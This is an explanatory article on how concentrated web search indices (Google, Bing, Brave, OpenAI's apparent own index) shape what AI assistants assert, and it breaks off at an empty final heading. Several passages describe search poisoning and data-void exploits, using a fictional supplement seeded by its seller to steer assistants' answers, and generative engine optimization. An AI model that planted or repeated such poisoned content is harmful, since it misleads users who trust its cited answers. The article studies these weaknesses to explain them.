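# How the concentration of web search indices shapes what AI models assert

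## How a web page reaches an AI assistant's answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that learns to write text by training on a very large body of it. The assistant can answer a question from stored knowledge, meaning whatever the model can state from training alone, or it can search the web and write its answer from the results. An AI system that searches in this way is a search-based assistant. It sends its queries to a search index, a stored, searchable copy of web pages with the data needed to rank them. Few companies own an index that covers the whole web, and many assistants use those few indices. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 10% of people across 48 countries used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

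Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine a parent who asks an AI assistant whether Ulvexa, a fictional supplement, is safe for a child. In the example, a seller chose the name because nobody had written about it, then published a few web pages to promote it.

### Crawling and indexing

First a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, has to find the seller's page. The web has no central register, so according to Google's guide to how its search works, its crawler discovers new pages by following links from pages it already has or by using lists of addresses that site owners submit. Google's software then decides which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to fetch from each. A site owner can use a file named robots.txt to list what crawlers should leave alone.

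OpenAI runs separate crawlers for ChatGPT's search results and for text that may go into training, and a site owner can allow either one and block the other. A site that blocks the search crawler is left out of ChatGPT's search answers, although a bare link to it can still appear. OpenAI also fetches individual pages when a user's request calls for it, and robots.txt may not apply to those fetches.

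Then the index owner decides whether to keep the page. Google analyses the text and title, groups pages with similar content and chooses one to represent the group. It does not promise to index any page, and it gives low quality as one reason for leaving a page out. It also states that it takes no payment for crawling or ranking. In its advice to website owners, Google sets further conditions for AI answers. The page must be eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet, the short extract shown with each result, and the site's settings must include it in Google's generative AI features. The seller of Ulvexa will readily allow this, but a newspaper that objects to AI companies using its reporting may not, and its article on fake supplements will then be missing from the answer.

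### Whether to search at all

After the parent types the question, the model's first output determines whether a search happens. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists when Claude searches and when it answers directly. Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and facts that might have changed about particular people, organisations or products. It also searches whenever the user asks it to. It answers directly on established facts, mathematics and the fundamentals of science. Developers who build products on Claude can use standing instructions to encourage or discourage searching, and can cap the number of searches.

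*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this choice by giving five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were general knowledge and half were about news from two days in November 2025, too recent for the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and on 2 of the 200 general ones. They searched on 98–99% of the news questions that contained a year or a word like "recent", and on 77–82% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and often picked "not enough information" instead. GPT-5 mini got 37% of the news questions right without search and 83% with it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, each question ran once, and the vendors' models did not all receive the same instructions, so the exact rates may not carry over to current products. The general pattern fits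 what the developers describe.

Without search, the model has no information about Ulvexa and can at best say so. If search is on, the unfamiliar product name will probably trigger a query, and nearly everything specific that the assistant then asserts about Ulvexa comes from the index. Had the parent asked about vitamin D instead, the model might well have answered from stored knowledge, without using the index.

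### From question to ranked results

In the simplest design, the assistant forwards the user's question unchanged and writes its answer from the top results. Microsoft offers developers this mode for quick lookups. ChatGPT and Gemini usually rewrite the question first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher asking about drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT's first query to an outside search provider might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and after seeing the results it may send a narrower query about a single drug. ChatGPT can also add details from the user's approximate location and saved memories to its queries. For its AI answers, Google sends several related queries at once, a technique it calls query fan-out.

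The parent's question might become the searches "Ulvexa side effects children" and "Ulvexa ingredients", neither of which the parent chose. The wording matters because searches with different words can return pages from different parts of an index. Guerra and colleagues recall that in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" brought up separate clusters of pages.

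Google's models can use Google's own index. Kerche and colleagues note that many other assistants reach the web through search engines' APIs, which let one company's software query another's. An assistant may also get a search engine's results through a reseller, which packages them, or a scraper, which copies them automatically from the public results pages. Eylenburg's *Overview of Search, AI/LLM and Maps Providers* (2026) describes similar arrangements in ordinary search, where DuckDuckGo, Startpage and Yahoo are front ends for other providers' results. An intermediary can drop or reorder results, but it cannot retrieve a page from an index that lacks it.

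The index owner decides how to rank, or order, the pages that match a query. Google uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location and language. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) lists some of the signals search engines use, such as the words on the page, the text of links and the behaviour of earlier searchers. It also reports that fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page of results. An assistant, too, reads only some of the matching pages, and how far down the ranking it reads varies. Ranking almost entirely determines what an assistant reads about vitamin D, because thousands of pages compete, but it makes little difference for Ulvexa, because the seller wrote all the matching pages.

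### From results to a cited answer

The retrieval step fetches pages or passages for a query and gives them to the model. Sometimes the model gets little more than snippets. It may also open a page and look for a passage inside it. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, have separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it.

On OpenAI's platform, assistant developers can set how much search text reaches the model, restrict the search tool to stored copies of pages, and allow or block up to 100 domains. OpenAI's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows only five medical and public-health sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization. A health app with that setting would never receive the Ulvexa page. In newer versions of Claude's search tool, the model also writes and runs code that discards irrelevant results before they enter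 its context window, the text it can consider at one time.

The model then writes the answer. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) gives an early description of such systems. In its workflow, which is close to that of Bing's chatbot, one model rewrites the question, another summarises each source, and a third composes the answer. Current reasoning models search repeatedly instead, refining their queries as they read. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, and comparative research takes ten or more.

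Citations link parts of the answer to web pages. For each supported segment of a Gemini answer, Google returns the start and end positions and the sources behind it. These links are useful, but OpenAI models often consult more pages than they cite, and OpenAI warns users that citations can be outdated or wrong. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites a 2023 audit of four search-based assistants in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The products have changed since that audit.

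Guerra and colleagues define four outcomes that fit the Ulvexa case well. The seller's page is *cited* if the answer includes its claim and a link to it, *used* if the answer includes only the claim, *listed* if it includes only the link, and *absent* if it includes neither. When the page is used without a link, the parent has no way to notice it.

### A list of links and a single answer

If the parent searched for Ulvexa on a conventional search engine, the results page would show a handful of unfamiliar sites, perhaps a forum thread, and no hospital or regulator. Guerra and colleagues argue that this odd mix is a warning, and a fluent paragraph with a few citations hides it. An assistant could state the warning, but the assistants in their experiments flagged only 26.8% of the planted content that they cited or used.

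The written answer has advantages. Kerche and colleagues cite research in which text further removed from its sources was easier to understand but less transparent. A results page also influences readers, since its order affects what they click. In their own comparison of three search engines and four language models, covering 1,901 news events from 2025 in nine Latin American countries, Kerche and colleagues found that the language models returned a less diverse set of news sources. Readers of a written answer therefore see less of the source selection, and the selection itself can be narrower.

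### Model belief

*Model belief* here means what a deployed model asserts when asked. If ChatGPT tells the parent that Ulvexa is safe, it believes so in this sense, regardless of what happens inside the network.

The definition covers only what the model asserts, because anyone can observe that and it is what reaches the parent. Martinez points out that people who publish web content generally cannot observe the full set of retrieved pages, the scores that reordered them or the model's internal states. Pathirage and Srijomkwan faced the same limit, because the commercial interfaces they used expose actions, such as a search or an abstention, but no calibrated confidence. They also found that what looked like a model recognising a gap in its knowledge was partly a reaction to the word "recent", which is a reason not to infer too much from behaviour.

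Martinez writes the last step of the process as a function:

(Y, C) = g(q, π(R)₁…ₖ, u, e, t, ε)

Y is the answer and C is its citations. On the right, q is the question, π(R)₁…ₖ is the top k results after ranking, u is the user's circumstances (language, location, history), e is the assistant, t is the date and ε is chance. Because of ε, answers to the same question can vary, so a belief is a rate. To measure it, one would ask the assistant the Ulvexa question many times and count the share of answers that call the product safe. The sources also vary. In one audit that Martinez reviews, covering four engines over 45 days, the sources for a question on different days overlapped by only about 0.34–0.42, measured as the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on either.

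The function also isolates the index's contribution, because the index enters only through the results, π(R)₁…ₖ. If a tester changes the results while holding the other terms steady, and the rate of "safe" answers changes, then the results caused the change in belief.

### Points of control

A point of control is a place in the supply chain where one party's decision changes the answers of many systems. Most decisions along the Ulvexa route have a narrower effect, such as a site owner's robots.txt, which covers one site, or a developer's list of blocked domains, which covers one product. But when an index owner drops or demotes a site, the results change for every assistant that uses the index, and their developers may never find out.

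Both the owner of a search index and outsiders can influence what it returns. The owner is entitled to set the rules for crawling, inclusion and ranking, and even a well-meant rule can change a great many answers. Outsiders study those rules and exploit them to get their own text to the top. The attacker in Guerra and colleagues' study can only publish pages, and has no privileged access to the model or ability to tamper with the search engine. These two kinds of control need different remedies, because limiting the owner's power doesn't stop outsiders from gaming an honestly run index, and better spam filters don't constrain the owner. The owner's rules can also create opportunities for outsiders. For example, a preference for fresh pages helps whoever publishes first after a shooting or a disaster.

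Search engine optimization (SEO) is the ordinary trade of shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or repeat it. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term, and *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) still defines it similarly. That paper tests GEO on published pages for 80 fictional brands. Google tells website owners that ordinary SEO remains the right approach for its AI answers because they use the same index and ranking systems.

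Search poisoning means placing misleading text where search will return it, to change answers. It uses the same channel as honest optimization, so the two can't be told apart by technique alone. Martinez would distinguish them by truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions.

A data void is a search topic on which little or no reliable content exists. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, where one new website with a little SEO could reach the first page of results fairly easily. That void arose by accident, but the seller of Ulvexa created one deliberately by inventing a word and being the only person to write about it.

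## Which search indices supply the main AI assistants

By Brave's count, only three American companies have a search index that can produce all of its own results: Google, Microsoft and Brave itself, a small browser maker. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) repeated that count in an opinion on how to remedy Google's monopoly in web search. In April and May 2025, the court heard sworn testimony from executives at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, some of whom explained where their AI assistants get search results. Such testimony is stronger evidence than a news report or an outside test, but it is a year and a half old, and some of the arrangements have probably changed.

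### The supplier map

Google's assistants use Google's index, but they do not all receive the same results. A language model generates AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary search results, from those results. The Gemini app uses FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents and uses only part of Google's ranking. FastSearch is quicker, but its results are worse. A page that ranks high on Google could therefore be missing from the results Gemini receives. Other companies can base their models' answers on Google results through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, but they receive only information from the results, not the ranked list. Google has several such agreements, so an assistant with no visible connection to Google may still depend on its index.

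Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, uses Bing. In testimony that the U.S. Department of Justice excerpted for the trial, Bing executive Michael Schechter gave the example of a user who asks Copilot for great pizza restaurants nearby. If few people search Bing for local businesses, Copilot has few past queries to learn from and may write a poor search query. Even a good query can return only results that Bing has.

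Several other developers buy from more than one supplier. Kahn (2025) reported in *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason to cheer* that Meta used both Google and Bing. Meta and Perplexity were also customers of SerpApi, an Austin company that scrapes Google's results. According to The Information, Brave sells access to its index to Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere. Perplexity has also built its own index for $10 million, and Meta has been crawling the web to build one. How Meta and Perplexity divide their searches among these sources is unknown.

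The evidence is thinnest for Claude, Grok and the Chinese assistants. *The Moat of the Search Index*, from the newsletter robonomics, names Brave as Claude's supplier but cites no source. The District Court described Grok as running on xAI's own model and connecting to the social network X, but did not mention a search supplier. Eylenburg lists four Chinese assistants and the models behind them, but not where their search results come from.

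| Assistant | Source of search results | Kind of evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Google's AI answers | Google's index | Sworn testimony, company documentation | 2025–26 |
| Copilot | Bing | Sworn testimony | 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Its own index, Microsoft, scraped Google results, local-listing sites | Sworn testimony that OpenAI was building an index; reporting and outside measurement for the rest | 2025–26 |
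| Meta AI | Google, Bing, Brave, SerpApi; own index under construction | Court finding for Google; reporting for the rest | 2024–25 |
| Perplexity | Its own index, Brave, SerpApi | Sworn testimony for its own index; reporting for the rest | 2024–25 |
| Mistral | Brave | Reporting | 2024–25 |
| Claude | Possibly Brave | One commentator's statement | Undated |
| Grok | Unknown | None | – |
| DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, z.AI | Unknown | None | – |

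### OpenAI's search for a supplier

ChatGPT has the best-documented supply chain, largely because its head, Nick Turley, testified for the government on 22 April 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025) reported that ChatGPT was using Bing's technology at the time. Turley told the court about "significant quality issues" with a supplier referred to as "Provider No. 1", which TechSpot thought was probably Bing. MLex reported that OpenAI noticed the problems when it compared the supplier's results with Google.com's.

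In July 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search API. Google declined in August because, according to an email shown at Google's antitrust trial, the arrangement would involve too many competitors. OpenAI was also building its own index and hoped to answer about 80% of ChatGPT's searches from it. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, testified that OpenAI was "nowhere near close" to that target and that an outside supplier would remain critical in the near and medium term.

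The 80% figure reflects what the search industry calls the 80–20 problem. A company with enough money can fairly quickly build an index that handles 80% of queries. The rest are mostly long-tail queries, which few people make and whose answers may be on obscure pages that the company's crawler hasn't found. Turley estimated that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries. If so, even the 80% target is hard, because long-tail queries would have to make up at least 30 of those 80 percentage points. He considered 100% attainable in the long term but too uncertain to plan for. He said he would want to reconsider the strategy if OpenAI didn't have an index it could be proud of within five years.

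Turley had a motive to stress how far behind OpenAI was, because the company stood to gain from an order making Google share its data, and the court later ordered some sharing. But he was under oath, and Apple executive Eddy Cue gave similar testimony. Cue thought AI companies already had excellent language models, and that the size of their search indices was the main thing keeping them from challenging Google.

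Google's refusal did not keep its results out of ChatGPT. Kahn found that SerpApi had once listed OpenAI as a customer but had removed the logo from its website by September 2025. The SEO consultant Solis, in *Confirmed*, tested the connection between Google and ChatGPT that July with a new web page listing four tools. At first neither Google nor Bing had indexed the page, and ChatGPT could not find it. A few hours after Solis submitted it to both, it appeared in Google's results but not in Bing's, and ChatGPT could name one of the four tools, in text that matched Google's snippet. After Bing indexed the page too, ChatGPT's text changed to match a different Google snippet. The test covered only one page and could not show who fetched the snippets for OpenAI, but the matching text is hard to explain unless Google's results were reaching ChatGPT somehow.

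### The Peec investigation

*ChatGPT built its own search index* (Rudzki, September 2026) gives much more detail. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells monitoring of AI answers and therefore benefits if clients believe that ChatGPT's search is complicated and changes often. Most of the evidence comes from data that ChatGPT's servers send to the user's browser while ChatGPT writes the answer. Between 21 May and 21 July 2026, this data included a field named "result_source", whose value was always Labrador, Bright, Oxylabs or SERP. Rudzki identifies Labrador as OpenAI's own index and the other three as outside scrapers.

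Labrador appears to be several indices. Rudzki found one for the general web and separate ones for news, PDFs, YouTube, arXiv, Wikipedia, local businesses, finance, law, medicine, shopping and images. They store the full text of pages and the dates the pages were crawled and published. In mid-August, 8% of chats were in an experiment named "prefer-index-over-serp-v3", which seems to have tested OpenAI's product index against scraped results for shopping questions.

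Two other tests support the idea that OpenAI stores pages on a large scale. Rudzki's colleague Metehan Yesilyurt published a website with a billion pages to see how many ChatGPT would crawl. By early September it had fetched 6 million and was making 35,000 requests an hour, which would be wasteful if OpenAI threw the pages away. The team also asked ChatGPT for the homepages of several SEO news sites in lockdown mode, which blocks live browsing, and still got content from them.

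Alongside Labrador, Rudzki counts at least eight outside suppliers. Three are the scraping channels, and two are Yelp and TripAdvisor, which provide local listings. Another two are channels labelled b1 and b3, whose operators Rudzki could not identify. The eighth is Web IQ, a Microsoft service that provides AI systems with web results. Rudzki reports that Microsoft names ChatGPT and Copilot among the products Web IQ powers. Peec AI has also seen Bing named as a source in Deep Research, ChatGPT's mode for longer investigations.

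The eight suppliers draw on fewer than eight indices, because Bright and Oxylabs both scrape Google and b3 leads to Google Maps. Another Peec employee, Malte Landwehr, tested the connection to Google by choosing a website that got no visitors from search and asking only ChatGPT about it on certain days. On those days, Google's reporting tool for site owners showed a jump in the site's search traffic.

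Court records and OpenAI's pages confirm the outline of this account. Turley testified that OpenAI was building an index, and OpenAI's documentation describes its search crawler and its use of outside search providers. The name Labrador, the list of specialised indices and the identity of the scrapers are based on Peec's reading of labels in ChatGPT's data. Those labels can't be used to work out what share of answers comes from each source, so OpenAI's progress towards its 80% target is unknown. Rudzki says the original deadline for that target was the end of 2023. If that is right, OpenAI missed it by more than a year, since Turley testified in April 2025 that the company was still far from the target.

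### The end of the Bing interfaces

For years, developers without their own search index could buy Bing's results through an API. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft gave customers 91 days' notice that it would shut the service down on 11 August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* (2025) reproduced the notice, which applied to free and paying customers and ended new sign-ups immediately.

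The heise online article *Now AI agents are coming*, citing insiders who spoke to *Wired*, reported that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep access to Bing for the long term, while small developers would not. Meta could have been in either group, so its reported use of Bing may or may not have continued.

As a replacement, Microsoft suggested Grounding with Bing Search, a tool for AI agents on its cloud platform. ("Grounding" means basing a model's answer on retrieved text.) It costs $35 per 1,000 searches, while PPC Land (2025) put the old prices at $6 to $25, depending on the tier. A developer making 100,000 searches a month on the cheapest old tier would pay $3,500 instead of $600, plus the cost of the agent service that the tool requires.

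The new tool also gives developers less control. The old API returned a list of results, which a developer could filter, reorder or combine with another supplier's. With the new one, Microsoft's agent decides whether to search, reads the results and writes a response. The developer gets that response with its citations and a link to the Bing query, but never sees the raw text the model read. If a Bing result caused an error in the response, the developer would have to trace it back from the citations.

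Brave was an obvious alternative for the displaced developers, although how many switched to it is unknown. Its search engine used Bing's results until 2023, about two years after launch, when Brave finished replacing them with its own. In 2025 it offered 2,000 free queries a month and charged $5 or $9 per 1,000 after that, well below Microsoft's new price. Brave's chief operating officer, Brian Brown, told *Wired* he suspected that Microsoft was acting against competitors and concentrating on large customers and AI. Brave competes with Microsoft for customers, so Brown is not neutral, but the reported exception for large customers fits his suspicion. Two European search engines, Ecosia and Qwant, were also developing an index together.

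Small developers already had so few indices to choose from that a single decision by Microsoft forced them to find a new source within three months. Some moved to Brave, which is independent of Bing, but those who moved to a scraper may only have replaced Microsoft's index with Google's.

### Counting the effective suppliers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

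H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's fraction of the total. H is 1 if one supplier has everything, and it falls towards 0 as the market splits into many small shares. The effective number of suppliers, 1/H, is the number of equally large suppliers that would give the same H.

Consider a hypothetical market of five assistants, each with a fifth of all searches. If each has its own index, H is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, which means five effective suppliers. If three of them share an index, that index has a share of 0.6, so H is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, or about 2.3 effective suppliers, although users still see five competing products.

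Resellers and scrapers can hide the fact that assistants share an index. Suppose the three assistants each buy from a different reseller, and all three resellers copy results from the same index. Anyone who counted contracts would find five suppliers and calculate H as 0.20, when the true figure is 0.44. If a fourth assistant answers half its searches from its own index and half from scraped copies of the shared one, the shared index's share rises to 0.7. The other two indices have 0.1 and 0.2, H is 0.54, and the effective number falls to about 1.9. To calculate H correctly, an investigator would need to know the origin of every result and how many searches went to each source. Peec's data gives some of the origins for ChatGPT but not the number of searches.

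The assistants also differ greatly in size. The District Court recorded Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025: 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, over 200 million for Meta AI, 140 million for Gemini, 75 million for Grok, 50 million for DeepSeek and 30 million for Perplexity. Even if each of the six had its own index, those numbers would give an H of about 0.53, or 1.9 effective suppliers. The figures are old, leave out Claude, Copilot and AI Overviews, and include many queries that needed no search. But ChatGPT has about 71% of the total, so any realistic estimate will depend mostly on where ChatGPT gets its results, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure that mixture.

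The Herfindahl index also doesn't measure whether separate search indices return different pages. Two independent companies could crawl the same popular sites and rank them similarly, so some researchers instead compare the domains that assistants cite.

### Whether the large indices are losing their advantage

robonomics argues that for most queries the advantage of a large search index is largely gone. A person types one query, looks at the first result or two, and blames the search engine if they are bad. An assistant that searches repeatedly and combines many results depends less on any one ranking. On this view, ChatGPT could give good answers from Bing because it worked harder than a human searcher would. The newsletter does expect gaps to remain for very rare or oddly phrased questions, for events only minutes or hours old, and for topics full of spam.

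Those exceptions may cover a lot of what people ask. Turley estimates that more than half of what ChatGPT's users want falls into the first. The court also cites a study of a year of desktop searches on Bing, in which more than 38.7% were for queries that people made fewer than 100 times. A reply to the newsletter argues that although strong models can make up for weak search results, developers under pressure to cut costs may send more questions to small models, which would rely more on search and cope less well with bad results.

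A second argument, from Tech Policy Press, is that others can replicate Google's index in-house, since both ChatGPT and Neeva, an AI-based search engine, began without access to it. The court record partly supports this. Neeva could answer 60% of queries itself within three years, and Brave reached 100% in about two. Perplexity's executive testified that enlarging its $10 million index further might improve quality only "somewhat". The percentages measure how many queries an index can answer, not how good the answers are. OpenAI had far more money than any of the three, but its head of product still described building an index as a project of many years.

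Both arguments are mainly about whether a smaller company can match Google's quality, which is a separate question from who can influence an assistant's answers. An assistant that searches Bing ten times can get around a bad ranking, but it can't find a page that Bing has left out. An in-house index provides a way around such omissions, and the more assistants have one, the fewer of them a single outside company can affect. But it also lets the assistant's developer decide which pages to leave out. If OpenAI eventually answers nearly all of ChatGPT's searches from Labrador, OpenAI, rather than Google or Microsoft, will be able to change those answers by dropping a site, and ChatGPT may have the largest audience of any assistant.

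## How inclusion and ranking decide which sources a model sees

An assistant can miss a relevant page because the index doesn't include it, which more searching can't fix, or because the page ranks too low. An assistant that reads only the top ten results will miss a page ranked fortieth, but may still find it by rewording the query.

### Pages that never enter the index

No crawler can fetch the whole web, so index owners limit how many pages they fetch from each site in a given period, a limit the search industry calls a crawl budget. A site gets a larger budget if its server responds quickly and its pages are popular or change often. The limit has little effect on large newspapers, but crawlers may not fetch the older pages of a small site. An assistant's user can't tell whether a page is missing because the crawler didn't fetch it or because nobody wrote it.

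Site owners can also keep crawlers out, either by asking in robots.txt or by refusing their connections. If many newspapers do this while sellers and propagandists don't, the index becomes less reliable even though its owner never decided anything about quality. A user might notice that a famous newspaper never appears in the citations, but couldn't tell whether it blocked the crawler or ranked too low.

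Content licences can leave a site's pages in one search index but not another. In 2024 Reddit licensed its posts to Google, then blocked the crawlers of search companies that had not agreed to its terms. New Reddit threads stopped appearing in Bing. Reddit denied that the Google deal was the reason, but for a time Google's index had Reddit posts that Bing's lacked. In such cases, the site and the index owner together decide what the index includes. A user could discover the missing posts only by comparing assistants that use different indices.

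### Publishers that opt out of AI answers

Many publishers want to appear in ordinary search results but not in AI answers. For a long time, Google's main tools for opting out of AI answers also affected the ordinary listing, for example by removing its snippet. On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed the *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to give publishers separate, effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content.

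The CMA could impose this because it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search the previous October. Williams reported in *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results* that Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, Google told the CMA that it could build controls for individual pages but would need all nine months. Google had already announced in March that it was working on a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search.

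The order covers AI features for British users (Chan, 2026, Associated Press), so the same question could in future draw on different sources in London and New York. Publishers decide whether to opt out, within the choices Google offers. Someone reading an AI Overview might notice that a source is missing from the summary, because the publisher's page may still appear in the ordinary results below. The Gemini app doesn't have such a list.

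### Legal delisting

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove links from searches for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. This applies the right to be forgotten to search engines. The search company judges each request first, and anyone it refuses can go to a data protection authority or a court. The page stays online and can still rank for searches that don't include the name. In 2019 the court added that EU law does not require Google to remove the links worldwide.

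Both limits cause problems for assistants. Suppose a user in Paris asks about a businessman's bankruptcy twenty years ago. If the assistant searches for his name through a server in the United States, it may receive a link that Google hides from people in France. If it searches for his company's name instead, the link could appear in either country. An assistant that receives the European results may tell the user that it found nothing.

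Google shows a notice on its European results pages for most searches that look like a person's name, whether or not it has removed any results. A careful reader can infer from the notice that the list may be incomplete. Someone using an AI assistant won't see the notice unless the assistant passes it on.

### State censorship

China is the best-documented case of a government controlling search results. *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, covers eight search services available in China, including Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing. The researchers wrote queries that should always return something, so an empty page indicated a filter. They then narrowed each blocked query down to the words that had triggered the filter, and found more than 60,000 filtering rules in total.

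The three web search engines usually censored a query by returning results only from a list of authorised sites, which Citizen Lab calls soft censorship. They rarely blocked a query completely. In October 2022 the researchers tested 326 domains against 83 names that were sensitive on all three engines. Bing allowed 92 domains for every name, and 82 of those were news sites, mostly state-approved. Baidu used two main lists, of 70 and 301 domains, and Sogou's shortest list had 13.

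The number of rules is a poor measure of how much each company censors. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character for Xi, the surname of China's president. Bing had one, but it applied to every query containing that character, including the name of an actress. To compare the rules' reach, Citizen Lab counted the pages that matched each rule in the Canadian version of Bing. By this measure, Bing's political and religious censorship was broader than Baidu's, while Baidu filtered more content about sex, illegal goods and other crime.

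The search company writes the list to meet the government's requirements. Soft censorship is hard to notice because the search page still shows results. An assistant that wrote from those results could cite several news outlets and appear well sourced.

These lists applied to Bing's mainland Chinese region, and Citizen Lab treated Canadian results as uncensored, so the study doesn't show that assistants elsewhere received filtered pages. But Microsoft's Chinese filters have sometimes affected searches outside China. According to Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly censors searches for politically sensitive Chinese personalities*, Bing blocked searches in 2021 for "Tank Man", the unidentified protester near Tiananmen Square, in countries including the United States, France and Singapore. Microsoft blamed human error. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) later found that Bing left sensitive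 Chinese names out of its search suggestions in the United States and Canada. A company that buys from an index can unintentionally pass on its supplier's censorship. In Vice's *Bing censors Chinese names in United States*, DuckDuckGo said that it censored nothing itself, that Bing was a primary search partner, and that it would try to fix any problem with the suggestions.

Chinese assistants can also block material after retrieving it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 test of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen with search on. The researchers asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated each five times, and decrypted the traffic between the service and the browser. Of the 240 versions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least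 once and Doubao blocked 14.

Decrypted traffic showed that on 121 occasions Kimi completed a search, sent the links to the browser, and only then blocked the answer. The domains that the five services returned most often included Wikipedia and the New York Times, which China's national firewall blocks, so the services could retrieve pages that people in mainland China could not normally open. Two services also showed signs of favouring their owners' sites. Baidu-Chat returned a baidu.com link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, a news platform with the same owner.

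Users can often notice this later kind of blocking, because an answer vanishes halfway through or a message suggests changing the subject, but they can't see whether the search had already left something out. All five services have changed since the tests.

### What moves a page up or down

The best-known ranking signal is links. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, traces it to PageRank, the method that Google introduced in 1998. A page's score r(p) depends on the scores of the pages that link to it:

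r(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ r(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages in the index, d is a constant usually near 0.85, and the sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q. Each page divides its influence among the pages it links to, so a link from a prominent page with few other links counts the most. PageRank makes it harder for an unknown site to reach the top by buying or fabricating links, but it favours old and well-connected sites, which have had longer to collect links.

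Clicks give search engines evidence of what people found useful. Friedmann describes a Google system from 2015 that considered click-through rates and the searcher's location. But people mostly click on results near the top, so a page can earn clicks because it already ranks well. People's clicks helped to form the rankings an assistant uses when it reads ten results, even though the assistant doesn't click like a person.

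Ranking recent pages higher is useful for news and prices, but it also favors sites that publish constantly over a careful page from five years ago, and it gives site owners a reason to change a page's date without improving it.

A query's language determines which pages can match it well, and some languages have far less independent reporting than others. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools in July 2026 with ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources and systems the tools use in each language. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the test used only ten claims.

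Search engines differ in how well they use a person's location to find local news. When Kerche and colleagues asked about events in Peru as a local user would, the share of Peruvian news outlets in the results differed by more than 20 percentage points between Google and the other search engines. They also cite an estimate that more than 78% of the world's domains are registered in the United States and Europe, so search engines have fewer local pages to promote in much of the world.

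Many newer systems also compare meanings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then scores a page by how closely its embedding matches the question's. This finds useful pages that share no words with the question. But the network learns from examples what counts as a good match, and it can learn to score pages on features that have little to do with relevance.

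### Whether rankers prefer machine-written text

Several studies from 2024 found that neural rankers placed passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning. If search engines ranked pages this way, AI-written pages would reach assistants more often, and the assistants' answers could in turn become new web pages.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 neural rankers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions. Each of the top five results is weighted by 1/log₂(1 + i), where i is its rank, so higher places count more. The score is the human passages' share of the total weight minus the machine passages' share. For example, if machine-written passages took ranks 1, 3 and 5, they would have 64% of the weight, and the score would be −0.28.

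Five of the rankers were trained on large sets of questions and passages that people had labelled as relevant. All five favoured the machine-written text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Results for the other eight rankers were mixed, and one, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 datasets.

The researchers then trained three of the mixed rankers on labelled data, and all three shifted towards machine-written text. On one dataset, a ranker called Contriever went from a clear preference for human text (+0.280) to almost none (+0.012). This is good evidence that the training causes the preference. Huang and colleagues think this happens because both machine-written passages and the passages that people label as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection. But the correlation between fluency and ranking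 score was very weak, at about −0.02 to −0.03 on a measure where lower values mean more fluent text, so fluency can't be the whole explanation.

The finding therefore holds for one common way of training rankers, but not for neural rankers in general. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews research that found no consistent preference in older systems that match keywords. Google and Bing combine many signals, and none of these experiments tested their full ranking systems.

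### Whether search concentrates attention

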